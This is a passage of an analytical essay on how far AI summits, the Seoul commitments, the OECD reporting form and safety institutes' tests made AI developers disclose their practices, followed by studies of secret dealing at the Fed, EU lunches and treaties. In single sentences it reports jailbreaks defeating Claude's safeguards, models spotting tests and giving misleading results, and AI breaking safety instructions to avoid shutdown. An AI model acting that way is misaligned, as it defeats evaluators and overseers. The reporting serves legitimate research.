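Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which the risks from a model would become "intolerable", to describe how it would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not. The companies were to publish their thresholds before the Paris summit in early 2025. More companies signed later, and the UK government last added names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

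There were 20 signatories in the end. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that tests AI models, shows that 12 of them had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline:

| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
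| Partial | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Nothing published | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The summit can't be credited with all 12. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first such documents to September 2023, before even the Bletchley Park summit. Anthropic and OpenAI both had frameworks by the end of that year. Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit, perhaps with the meeting in mind.

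The dates of some later frameworks are better evidence that the summit mattered. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Five companies from three countries would be unlikely to publish so close together unless they were trying to meet the deadline. xAI published a draft in the same period and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

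Some of these companies may have had no such policy before they promised to publish one. If so, the summit led them to write new rules rather than reveal existing ones, which may be more valuable. If a company has to decide in advance how much hacking ability is too much, its engineers can cite that limit when a manager wants to release an agent early.

A company's published framework is still a poor guide to how it behaves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has outside reviewers grade developers for its *AI Safety Index*. The *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that more companies were evaluating their models for severe risks, and that xAI and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had shared more about their evaluations. But the reviewers thought that the evaluations covered too few risks and that the outside testers were not truly independent.

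The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Mistral last. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework. Mistral had signed but had not published one at METR's December count, and DeepSeek had never signed. An advocacy group runs the index, and it grades much more than compliance with the commitments, so it doesn't measure the summit's effect. But xAI's grade suggests that a company can keep the promise to publish and still do badly on safety.

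### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

No court or regulator can enforce the Seoul commitments, so a company that breaks them risks mainly embarrassment. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that the risk of embarrassment is a weak deterrent.

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a model card and soon made it available to anyone with a free account. When reporters asked why there was no card, a Google executive said that the release was "experimental", that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. In mid-April Google published a card of about six pages, which experts criticised for leaving out most of the safety results. A fuller version followed at the end of the month, about five weeks after the release.

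In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. It also told a journalist that it had given the institute access to the model only after releasing it in March.

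Google's defence was stronger than its critics acknowledged. The signatories had promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments and to explain outsiders' role in testing. But the text sets no deadline for documenting each new model and lets companies withhold some sensitive commercial information, so a company could publish a model card five weeks late and argue that it had broken no rule. The critics' best reply was that calling a product "experimental" is a weak excuse once millions of people can use it, because assessments are meant to happen before people are exposed to the risk.

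The dispute led Google to say when the British institute had received the model. Without the Seoul promise, reporters and politicians would have had a weaker reason to ask, and Google might not have answered. But the answer came five months late, and mostly through the efforts of campaigners and journalists. Google is also one of the world's most closely watched companies. A smaller developer, or one testing an agent internally, would probably have escaped attention.

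Google published a model card with Gemini 3 Pro on the day it launched that November. The criticism may have made the company more careful, but European rules on documenting such models had also begun to apply in August and may explain the change.

### The G7 questionnaire

The G7's reporting scheme has produced more company documents than any summit has. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says the first version of the form had 39 questions in seven sections. These covered how an organisation identifies and tests for risks, secures its systems, informs users about its models, assigns responsibility, labels AI-generated content, funds safety research and tries to benefit society. Whoever fills in the form must attest that the answers are true to the best of the organisation's knowledge, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework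 2.0*.

The OECD published 25 reports dated 2025. In May 2026 it introduced a simpler form, with different questions for organisations that build models and those that use them, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it (listed in OECD 2026). By the end of November, the OECD register held 35 reports dated 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and apparently Google had filed, as had the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea.

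More organisations are taking part, but not necessarily more frontier developers. Mistral pledged to file but had not done so by the end of November. Amazon filed in 2025 and pledged to do so again, but the register showed no new report from it. Neither Meta nor xAI appears in either year. Chinese developers can't take part because only organisations based in certain countries are eligible, and China is not one of them.

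The OECD states on the register that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. It also tells them to leave out anything confidential, because it publishes each report in full and does not want to release trade secrets or personal data by accident. The form is therefore designed to exclude most of what a company would otherwise have kept private.

If Firm A filled in the form in February, it could truthfully write that it tests its agents before release and has a committee to review the results. It would not have to mention that one agent still had four months of testing left, and its lawyers would probably consider that confidential.

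Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. Most answers in the reports were general and hard to verify. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results, and many did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do. This was partly because the questions often took the form "Does your organization do X?", which encouraged companies to say yes and offer reassurance.

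The best-known developers were often less specific than smaller firms, and several relied on links to documents they had already published. Companies largely chose how long their reports would be. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists reports of 10 pages for Anthropic, 28 for Google, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft. A short report isn't necessarily worse, since the company may have put the details elsewhere. But a linked page may have changed since the company filed its report, which makes it difficult to see whether a practice has improved or been dropped.

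Bogen and colleagues note that filling in the scheme's form can help a company find gaps in its own procedures, and that business customers can use the reports to compare suppliers. For a small firm with no published policies, the report may be the first account of its practices that outsiders have seen, while for OpenAI or Google it mostly gathers scattered public information in one place.

### Joint tests by the institutes

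Tests by AI security institutes could reveal more, because an institute can examine a model directly instead of relying on a company's word. The institutes' international network has published several joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, testers from different countries examined Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had already released. Exercises in 2025 covered how models behave in languages other than English and ways of testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

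These exercises were mainly meant to find out whether a laboratory in Singapore and one in London would get the same result from the same model, and how much small differences in their procedures mattered. Governments won't trust each other's tests without this work. But it told the public little about any developer's secrets, because anyone with enough computing power could have tested Llama.

Two British-American tests in late 2024 revealed more than any declaration or questionnaire has. The two countries' institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, then published their findings, some of which were unflattering. American testers reported that, in most cases, known jailbreaks got past the Claude safeguards they tested. They also found that o1 solved some cryptography problems that the comparison models could not.

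It is debatable how much of this is due to the summits. Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the Bletchley Park summit, which plausibly gave them a reason to move quickly. But the institutes got access to the models through agreements with each company, and those agreements could have existed without a summit.

The results also came out only when the companies were ready to release the models. An institute that finds a serious problem in February may not publish it until March, after the agent is in use, or may never publish it if the model stays inside the company. In the 1 March example, Country A's institute might know that the tests are unfinished but be unable to say so, because its own government is part of the deal.

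### What the scientific reports can see

Governments have also commissioned two scientific reports. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley Park summit. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, with contributions from about 100 experts. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and full editions appeared before the Paris and New Delhi summits. The UN's panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026.

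The experts on both work largely from published evidence. They can bring together thousands of papers, point out where researchers disagree and tell governments which claims to doubt, but they can't demand a company's internal test results. OpenAI announced striking scores for its o3 model in December 2024, after the first full safety report had been written. Bengio learned of the scores from the announcement, like everyone else, and added a note about them to the report.

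Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among those that reviewed the safety report. Their reviewers might correct a mistake using knowledge that isn't public, but each company decides what to share.

According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), most member states depend on AI systems "they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". The panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may get it only when it is too late. It also warned that leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results. If so, even a full set of company test results might not establish whether a model is safe.

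The panel reported that AI systems in laboratory experiments had broken safety instructions so they would not be shut down, but researchers had already published those experiments.

The reports may still make later disclosures more likely. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* noted that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. An official from one of those countries can now read a summary by 40 experts and ask a company why it hasn't tested for a danger they describe. There is no clear example yet of a company revealing something in response.

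### The UN Global Dialogue

The Dialogue in Geneva was much larger than a typical intergovernmental meeting on AI. The United Nations now says 163 countries sent delegations, fewer than the early accounts suggested. The co-chairs' summary also counts more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. However, *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, puts the number of participants above 4,200. Organisations and individuals sent in some 1,500 or 1,600 written submissions before the meeting. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026).

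The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs observed: AI holds promise but also has wide-ranging implications; countries have unequal access to computing power and skills; governments must protect human rights, especially those of children; and no single government or company can govern AI alone. Delegates could have written all four before the meeting, and none concerns a particular company, model or incident.

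According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include "red lines" against mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, AI that uses lethal force and AI that worsens chemical or nuclear threats. The four areas of convergence contain no prohibitions.

Governments did disclose some of their own positions, because the United Nations published their statements. The EJIL: Talk! article compares these statements and finds that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their positions on international human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Researchers can use this difference to see where a future agreement might fail. But because governments wrote the statements for publication, the statements are unlikely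 to mention any private understanding with a developer.

Supporters of the Dialogue make a fair point that at a summit with a few dozen governments, a small country may have no chance to ask about a system its citizens use every day. The United Nations promised in its publicity that every country would have "a seat at the table", and in this respect it did better than the Bletchley Park summit.

The US government largely stayed away from the Dialogue and was absent from its launch, although Microsoft and Meta joined it. The United States was the only country to push back against the Dialogue, and a US official, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. China supported the Dialogue. Since most leading developers are American, the government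 best placed to get information from them was the least interested in discussing it there.

Aneja and Gupta's main criticism is that the United Nations cannot turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. They add that participants seldom identified who was responsible for the harms they discussed, and said little about warfare or domestic surveillance. The published results support these criticisms. The Dialogue's mandate covers only civilian AI, which partly explains why warfare received little attention, but the gap between that mandate and companies' policies is growing. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

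The lack of enforcement powers can't be the whole explanation, though. The Seoul summit had none either, and it still got several companies to publish frameworks they might never have written otherwise. It did so through a specific request to named companies, with a deadline. Nobody in Geneva made a comparable request, although the 163 delegations could have done so without any new legal power.

The deputy head of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, regards binding global frameworks as essentially unachievable for now, according to Stokel-Walker's report from Geneva. The ITU is instead working on technical standards, including one for testing the large models on which other AI products are built. A common test could eventually make companies' claims easier to compare, if the companies agree to run it on their models and publish the scores.

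### Was it the forum?

The effect of these meetings is hard to separate from other influences on AI companies, most clearly in China. Reviewers for the 2025 Future of Life Institute index praised several practices of Chinese companies but noted that domestic regulation required some of them, including content labelling and incident reporting. A Chinese developer that reports incidents to its regulator may therefore be following Chinese law rather than acting on anything its government signed at a summit.

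Competition can encourage or discourage disclosure. Businesses that buy AI want to know that it is safe, so a developer may publish its policies to win customers, but it may not want rivals to learn what its next model can do. Bogen and colleagues also suggest that companies may resist reports that are easy to compare, because comparison would show whose practices are worse. A company could therefore be eager to publish a general policy but very reluctant to publish a test result, regardless of any forum.

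Comparing signatories with other companies doesn't solve the problem, because companies chose whether to sign. A developer that already took safety seriously had less to lose by promising to publish a framework. If signatories later disclosed more than other companies, the reason might only be that companies already inclined to disclose were more likely to sign.

The timing of the frameworks is better, though still limited, evidence of the summit's effect. Anthropic published one before any AI summit had met, so it didn't need the Seoul summit to prompt it. Mistral signed in Seoul but had published nothing ten months after the deadline, which suggests that the promise put little pressure on it. The summit seems to have made the most difference to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which had no framework of this kind before Seoul and published one just before the deadline. These are large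 firms with reputations to protect, and they may have found publishing a framework easier than explaining why they had none.

Even this comparison works only for the early period, because laws in the European Union and California now require large developers to publish or document much of what the Seoul signatories promised. A company that releases a framework today may just be complying with those laws.

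## Does opening talks to the public end secret dealing or move it?

When institutions outside AI have opened their dealings to the public, people have often kept dealing in private. Central bankers and EU ministers found other times and places to talk, and governments that had promised to publish their treaties made some agreements in forms the promise didn't cover. But openness also changed what people said in the formal meetings and may have improved some decisions.

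### Why watched negotiators posture

David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) uses game theory to compare public and private bargaining. In his model, a representative negotiates for constituents who can't be sure the representative shares their interests. If the constituents are watching, the representative can make a tough demand to prove loyalty.

Suppose that, instead of agreeing to the 1 March deal, Countries A and B are negotiating how long to delay both of their AI agents. Country A wants at least three months and Country B would accept up to four, so an agreement is possible, and Country A's minister knows it. But voters suspect the minister of being too friendly with Firm A, and with cameras in the room, the easiest way to reassure them is to demand six months. Country B refuses, the talks collapse, and both agents go into use untested. In private, demanding six months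 would not have reassured voters, so the minister would have been more likely to settle.

If the talks are private, however, voters who see a three-month delay can't tell whether it was the best their minister could get or a favour to Firm A. Closed talks therefore serve the public better when it has good reason to trust its negotiators, or when a breakdown would be very damaging.

*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* presents a related model in which the public doubts its negotiators' skill instead of their loyalty. A skilled negotiator is good at judging what the other side will accept. When the public can watch the whole process, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would in private, to pass as skilled.

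Publicity can also make negotiators more reasonable. A minister who wants to protect a national champion may be embarrassed to admit it on camera and so have to find an argument that appeals to other countries too. The political theorist Jon Elster called this the "civilising force of hypocrisy". LSE's *The trade off between transparency and efficiency in EU decision making* suggests that the country chairing an EU meeting can sometimes use publicity in this way to get an agreement.

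Private deals may also harm outsiders. The World Trade Organization encourages governments to settle disputes in private consultations before seeking a ruling. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of trade flows after these disputes, argues that this privacy lets the two sides make deals that hurt other countries. For example, Country A might privately agree to buy more of Country B's steel and then buy less from everyone else.

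### How an open meeting leads to a private one

These models compare open meetings with closed ones, but they don't let negotiators leave an open meeting to talk privately elsewhere. Swank and Visser (2007) allow this in *Is Transparency to no avail?*, which they describe as the first formal analysis of such "pre-meetings".

To see how their model works, imagine that five officials in Country A must decide whether a ministry should start using Firm A's agent. The agent is either safe or dangerous, with equal odds, and each official forms a private opinion about which it is. A competent official is always right, while an incompetent one might as well toss a coin. Nobody knows who is competent, including the officials themselves. Each official wants the best decision for the public but also wants to look competent, so each one's payoff is

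value of the decision to the public + w × r

where r is the probability, in the public's eyes, that the official is competent, and w is how much the official cares about this. The public won't find out for years whether the decision was right, so it has to judge the officials by comparing what they say.

Competent officials always agree, so any disagreement proves that somebody is incompetent. In a truly open meeting, this encourages honesty because each official wants to end up in the majority, and the best clue to what the majority thinks is the official's own opinion. All five officials therefore say what they believe and then make the best decision they can with the information they have, which is why the public wants open meetings.

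But a 3–2 split makes the minority look bad and denies the majority the credit that unanimity would have brought. All five therefore have a reason to meet the night before and agree on a shared position.

If the officials care only a little about their reputations, the pre-meeting does little harm. They pool their opinions, choose what is best for the public and merely hide their disagreement. If they care more, they may also change the decision. To apply Swank and Visser's method to invented numbers, suppose that each official has a 50% chance of being competent, that a safe agent would bring the public 5 units of benefit, and that a dangerous one would do 195 units of harm. Using the agent is then worthwhile only if all five officials think it is safe. If only four do, the agent is still about 96% likely to be safe, but using it has an expected loss of about 2 units.

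However, if the public believes that the officials approve an agent only when they all agree, approval raises the public's estimate of each official's competence from 50% to about 66%, and refusal lowers it to about 48%. Officials who care enough about this difference will privately agree to approve the agent even when one of them has doubts, and that official will praise it in public along with the rest. But the public knows that some approvals hide a dissenter, so it gives the officials less credit for approving, which limits their willingness to approve an agent despite doubts.

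In the model, the officials lean towards approval here because approval requires more agreement than refusal. If the agent looked so promising that only near-unanimous doubts could justify stopping it, they would be tempted to stop it too often.

The open meeting is still useful because the officials have to defend their private deal there. The official who cares least about reputation may speak up against a bad decision. Speaking up damages everyone's standing, so it is worth doing only if it changes the result. But once one official has dissented publicly, the others have less reputation left to protect, and enough of them may switch sides to stop the agent. Knowing this, the officials will avoid the worst deals. A fully closed process lacks this check, but a closed committee does have a formal voting rule. In a pre-meeting, the most senior or most threatening person may get their way,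 which makes the result harder to predict. The final version of *Is Transparency To No Avail?* (Swank and Visser, 2013) concludes that transparency doesn't improve accountability but might improve the decision.

Officials have less reason to hold pre-meetings if the public soon learns whether they were right. They can earn a good reputation by making correct predictions, so looking united matters less. They may still want to meet beforehand to improve their predictions, but those who care about their reputations and those who care about the result may want different decisions. Swank and Visser show that, because of this conflict, a truly open process with no pre-meeting can survive. Their basic model also assumes that one pre-meeting includes everybody, that the officials tell each other the truth there, and that they want the same thing for the public. It assumes too that officials lose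 nothing by holding the pre-meeting, so the result might not hold if they could lose their jobs or go to prison for doing so.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition also affects whether people deal in secret. In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman let people in a laboratory choose between public and private messages while they bargained. When participants had to compete for favours from whoever held power, they used the private channels to make backroom deals. Without that competition, they talked in public and divided the gains more equally. Requiring all messages to be public in the competitive version reduced the competition and made the results more equal. This is encouraging, but nobody can shut every private channel at a summit the way experimenters can in a laboratory.

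### The US Federal Reserve after 1993

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Before 1993, most members knew their meetings were taped but didn't know the Federal Reserve kept the tapes. That year, under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years, and it also released transcripts of earlier ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said when they knew the public would eventually read it.

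Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had warned that members would move their discussions to one-on-one talks before meetings, with "public meetings merely announcing already agreed-upon positions".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether members became less willing to disagree aloud, and found evidence that the transcripts had changed members' incentives. Their VoxEU summary adds that off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions were common before 1993, and that members relied more on prepared statements afterwards. They attribute this mainly to conformity, since a member who knows that others will read the transcript has more to lose by contradicting the chair. The study measures changes in what members said in meetings, so it doesn't show whether a member who stopped objecting there had objected privately the day before or just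 kept quiet.

*How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) used the same kind of data to look for pre-meetings. It compared 32 meetings in 1989–1992 with 32 in 1994–1997, counting how often voting members disagreed with the chair's proposal in discussion and in the formal vote. The paper reports totals and the governors' share, so the presidents' figures below are the difference between the two.

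| Type of dissent | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors, in discussion | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Governors, in the vote | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Regional presidents, in discussion | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Regional presidents, in the vote | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Timidity about publicity may not fully explain why the falls differed between the governors and the regional presidents, since both groups knew about the transcripts. The governors worked in the same building as Greenspan and could meet him beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote in his memoirs that Greenspan visited the governors before committee meetings to make sure of their votes. Later, Greenspan used the Board's own meeting on the Monday before the committee met, where Meyer found "a much truer give-and-take". The regional presidents did not attend these discussions.

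This is decent circumstantial evidence of displacement, but it has a serious gap. Meyer joined in 1996, so he could not compare these private discussions with what happened before the transcripts, and Greenspan may have been canvassing governors all along. The Board's membership also changed between the two periods, and the new governors may have agreed with him more. Swank and colleagues did consider whether monetary policy had become easier to set after 1993. They counted the meetings at which the committee departed from the direction it had signalled at the previous one, and found eight in the later period and five in the earlier one, which suggests that policy had not become easier to set. They call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

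Three economists later used software to sort the words in the transcripts into topics, and compared how the change affected different members. They found more conformity, but also more discipline, meaning that members seemed to prepare better, and they judged that the discussion had become more informative overall. Like Meade and Stasavage, they measured what members said in the meeting, not whether discussion had moved elsewhere. But their result weakens the idea that opening a meeting must reduce it to a formality. Members may have settled more beforehand and still made better arguments in the meeting.

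### Lunch at the EU Council

The EU's Council of Ministers, where national ministers negotiate European laws, used to be almost entirely secret. In 1994 The Guardian went to court after the Council refused to release documents. The Council argued that ministers often had to abandon their national instructions to reach agreement, which would be harder if the public could find out, but it lost the case. New rules in 2001 made access to documents the norm, and since 2009 the Council has livestreamed its debates on laws. Hillebrandt and Novak found that ministers and national leaders continued to defend a private "space to think" and developed ways to preserve it in their daily work.

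One such space is the Council's working lunch. Several people from each country attend a normal Council session, but usually only one per country attends a working lunch, along with a European commissioner and a senior official. Nobody takes minutes or circulates papers. Kleine and Huntington (2024), in *Negotiating with your mouth full*, collected data on these breaks from 1990 to 2019 and found that ministers came to use them much more often, frequently to discuss controversial subjects. Their use correlated with both reforms that made the Council more open and ministers' worries about political opposition to the EU at home.

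This is the most direct measurement of displacement in these studies, because it counts visits to an unrecorded setting instead of inferring them from silence in a recorded one. An earlier, incomplete draft by Kleine, *Negotiating with your mouth full*, explains the counting in more detail. Kleine searched agendas, minutes and press releases for mentions of breakfast, lunch and dinner, and found 790 such breaks across 2,270 Council meetings between 1990 and 2018. The number of meetings stayed at about 39 every six months, but the share with a meal break rose around 1995, 2000 and 2005.

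Kleine gives an example of private talks over lunch replacing a public debate. In 2013, agriculture ministers were negotiating a reform of farm subsidies in public when the chair stopped the session for lunch. When the cameras came back on, the chair announced that the ministers had reached a compromise but did not explain which countries had won concessions or dropped demands.

However, the figures do not prove that openness caused the change. New countries joined the EU in 1995, 2004 and 2007, and the larger meetings could have led ministers to seek quieter settings even if no rule had changed. Live streaming was the most dramatic step towards openness, but the draft shows no jump in 2009, and breaks fell sharply around 2013. The draft also probably undercounts lunches in the 1990s, since a news agency reported a few that the official documents missed, which would exaggerate the later rise.

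Foreign ministers held most of the recorded meals, and they often discussed the Middle East. The rule requiring public sessions covers laws, so these ministers had little need to use meals to avoid cameras, although they may still have wanted to avoid minutes. Meals where ministers discussed laws are better evidence that secret dealing moved, but they are much harder to count. Several Council officials told Kleine that ministers discussed laws over lunch, although this was against the spirit of the EU treaties.

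It also isn't clear that the ministers were trying to avoid accountability. In the draft, Kleine reported only a weak association with political conflict at home, while the published article found a connection with Euroscepticism. Officials interviewed for the draft said public sessions had become stiff and lunches let the Council keep reaching agreements. When the pandemic stopped ministers from meeting in person, they handed more of the work to their ambassadors, who could still meet. So even a ban on working lunches might only move the discussion elsewhere again.

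### Treaties that governments must publish

Governments have also tried to stop secret dealing by requiring each other to publish the result, regardless of how the talks were conducted. In the Treaty of London of 1915, Britain, France and Russia secretly promised Italy territory if it joined the First World War on their side. The Bolsheviks found this and other secret agreements in the Russian archives and published them in November 1917. Two months later, President Woodrow Wilson put "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" first among his Fourteen Points for ending the war.

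The League of Nations adopted half of this idea. Article 18 of its Covenant required members to register every new treaty with the League's secretariat, which would publish it, and said that no treaty would be binding until it was registered. If Countries A and B had signed the 1 March deal under this rule and kept it secret, Country A would have had no legal right to complain if Country B held back its agent. The drafters hoped that governments would see little point in a promise that the other side could break freely.

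Governments found ways around the registration rule in Article 18 of the League Covenant. France and Belgium made a military agreement in 1920 and registered an exchange of letters confirming that it existed, but kept the military terms secret. In August 1939 the Soviet Union, still a League member, signed a secret protocol with Germany dividing eastern Europe between them. Article 18 made the protocol non-binding, but neither government intended to enforce it in court. Both followed it for nearly two years because it suited them, until Germany attacked.

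The United Nations has a weaker rule. Article 102 of its Charter requires members to register their treaties, but an unregistered treaty remains binding, and the parties only lose the right to invoke it before a UN body. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 1994, in a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, when it ruled that registering an agreement late had not affected its validity. The agreement consisted of minutes signed by the two countries' foreign ministers. Bahrain said they were only a record of a discussion, but the Court ruled that they were binding, so calling a document minutes doesn't always prevent it from creating legal obligations.

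Megan Donaldson, a legal historian, argues in *The Survival of the Secret Treaty* (2017) that the reforms after the First World War did not abolish secret treaties. Officials accepted the principle of publication but still left room for exceptions. A later example is the Sèvres Protocol of 1956, in which Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed on a plan to attack Egypt. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, tried to have every copy destroyed. Britain and France made this agreement even though they were permanent members of the UN Security Council, which regularly met in public.

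National rules on reporting have had problems too. The American Case Act of 1972 requires the government to send Congress the text of its executive agreements, which are international agreements that the president makes without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. Oona Hathaway, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith obtained government records through a lawsuit and found that the government had failed to report many agreements and had often given Congress a poor explanation of its legal authority for others (*The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, 2020). Some of the failures that left Congress uninformed seem to have come from bad administration rather than deliberate concealment, since an agency that signs an agreement may forget to tell the State Department.

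The same three scholars later studied non-binding agreements, which governments intend to follow but which create no legal duty. For decades the Case Act did not cover these, so an official could avoid reporting an agreement by making it non-binding. In 2022 Congress extended the law to important non-binding agreements but exempted those made under the authority of the armed forces and intelligence agencies. An arrangement on military AI, such as the Shenzhen understanding, might fall within that exemption.

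### Did publication end secret alliances?

Secret military alliances seem to have become rarer. Raymond Kuo, in *Secrecy among Friends* (2020), shows that they were concentrated between about 1870 and the middle of the First World War. The decline therefore seems to have begun before the League's rule came into force in 1920.

The UN Charter removed the League's harsher penalty for secret treaties in 1945, but governments did not return to secret alliances on the old scale. This suggests that the penalty had not been holding them back. If it had, one would expect at least a partial revival.

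Norms are a more plausible explanation. Many people blamed secret alliances for turning a crisis in the Balkans into a world war, and a prime minister who signed one afterwards risked a scandal that earlier leaders had not faced. The League's rule may have strengthened this norm even if its legal penalty did little. The rule gave parliaments and journalists an official list of treaties, so they had grounds to complain if one was missing.

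The war also destroyed several of the empires that had made these alliances. Kuo argues that secrecy had spread through networks of allies, because a state whose most valuable alliance was secret tended to keep its others secret too. If so, breaking up the networks might have reduced secrecy without any new rule. Governments also came to want a different kind of alliance. NATO's members wanted the Soviet Union to know that they would defend each other, so a secret treaty would have been useless. And many countries' parliaments had to approve alliances, which is difficult to do in secret.

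The decline may also be smaller than it looks, because historians can only count the secret alliances they know about. The tsar's archives opened after a revolution, but many governments that made agreements during the Cold War still control their own files. In 1946, Britain and the United States signed a secret intelligence-sharing agreement that they didn't publish until 2010. It shows how long two democracies can keep a major agreement secret, although it wasn't the kind of military alliance Kuo counts.

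Norms and politics probably explain more of the decline than the registration rule does, although all three changed at nearly the same time and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Some dealings have also moved from treaties into less formal agreements. A president may sometimes choose an informal agreement because it is quicker or because the Senate would reject a treaty, rather than to hide it, but outsiders have much the same difficulty finding the text.

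### Would AI developers and governments do the same?

The central bankers and EU ministers had decisions to make in their meetings, so publicity gave them a reason to make those decisions elsewhere. At AI summits, by contrast, nobody votes on when Firm A's agent goes into use, and as far as outsiders know, nobody ever has. Opening a summit to the public can therefore move discussion of a joint statement elsewhere, but it can't move decisions about deployment because they aren't made at the summit.

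This also removes the main benefit that Swank and Visser found. In their model, officials have to bring their private deal to a public meeting, where a dissenter can stop it. The parties to the 1 March deal don't have to bring it before the Geneva summit or the UN Dialogue, so an engineer or junior minister with doubts has no formal opportunity to object.

The finding about pre-meetings probably applies best to governments. Officials from two countries can meet legally whenever they like, and can use a trade negotiation as an excuse. An EU working lunch has more than two dozen guests, any of whom might talk to a journalist, but two governments and two firms could settle a date on a call with four people. Kleine and Huntington could count lunches because the Council usually mentioned them in its documents, but nobody publishes a comparable list of calls between AI companies and ministries.

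Publicity might end a deal between competing firms instead of moving it to a private meeting. Greenspan took no legal risk by visiting a governor's office, but the heads of Firm A and Firm B would risk breaking competition law if they met privately to discuss release dates. Agranov and Tergiman's experiment gives more reason to worry about deals between firms and governments, because AI companies compete for contracts and favourable rules much as the participants competed for favours.

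Swank and Visser's argument about false shows of unity is also weaker when the public can see the results. If a company releases an agent to millions of customers and it starts breaking into their accounts, everyone will soon know who was right about the tests. If the agent stays inside the company or a defence ministry, outsiders may not hear about any damage it causes for years, if at all, and officials there can continue to protect each other's reputations.

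Stasavage's argument about posturing fits talks between the United States and China well. An American president who offered on live television to loosen chip controls in return for a Chinese promise on testing would invite accusations of weakness, and so would a Chinese leader who offered to let foreigners inspect a laboratory. They may need privacy even to discuss such a trade, but that gives them no reason to keep the final agreement secret.

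Treaty registration would miss much of the secret coordination on AI. The UN rule applies to agreements between states, and in 1952 the International Court of Justice held that an oil concession contract between Iran's government and a foreign company was not a treaty. The rule would therefore not cover Firm A's promise to supply its ministry or its agreement with Firm B. The two governments could also avoid the rule by describing their part as a non-binding understanding.

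Even if the rule did apply, its penalty might affect the wrong agreements. The governments behind the 1 March deal would lose nothing if they couldn't invoke it before an international court, because they would never want a judge to read it. Governments that had agreed to delay their agents might want to be able to invoke their agreement in court, since each would fear that the other would secretly go first.

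## Can openness make a technology race or a cartel worse?

Openness can make a technology race or a cartel worse, depending on what the information is about and what people can do with it. A developer that learns its rival is a week behind may cut its own tests short. Firms that can watch each other closely may sustain an agreement that harms the public without meeting in secret. But two governments that have agreed to delay their AI agents each need a way to check that the other is keeping its word, which is a good argument for openness.

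### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

An early warning came from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ. The team then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

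capability − safety
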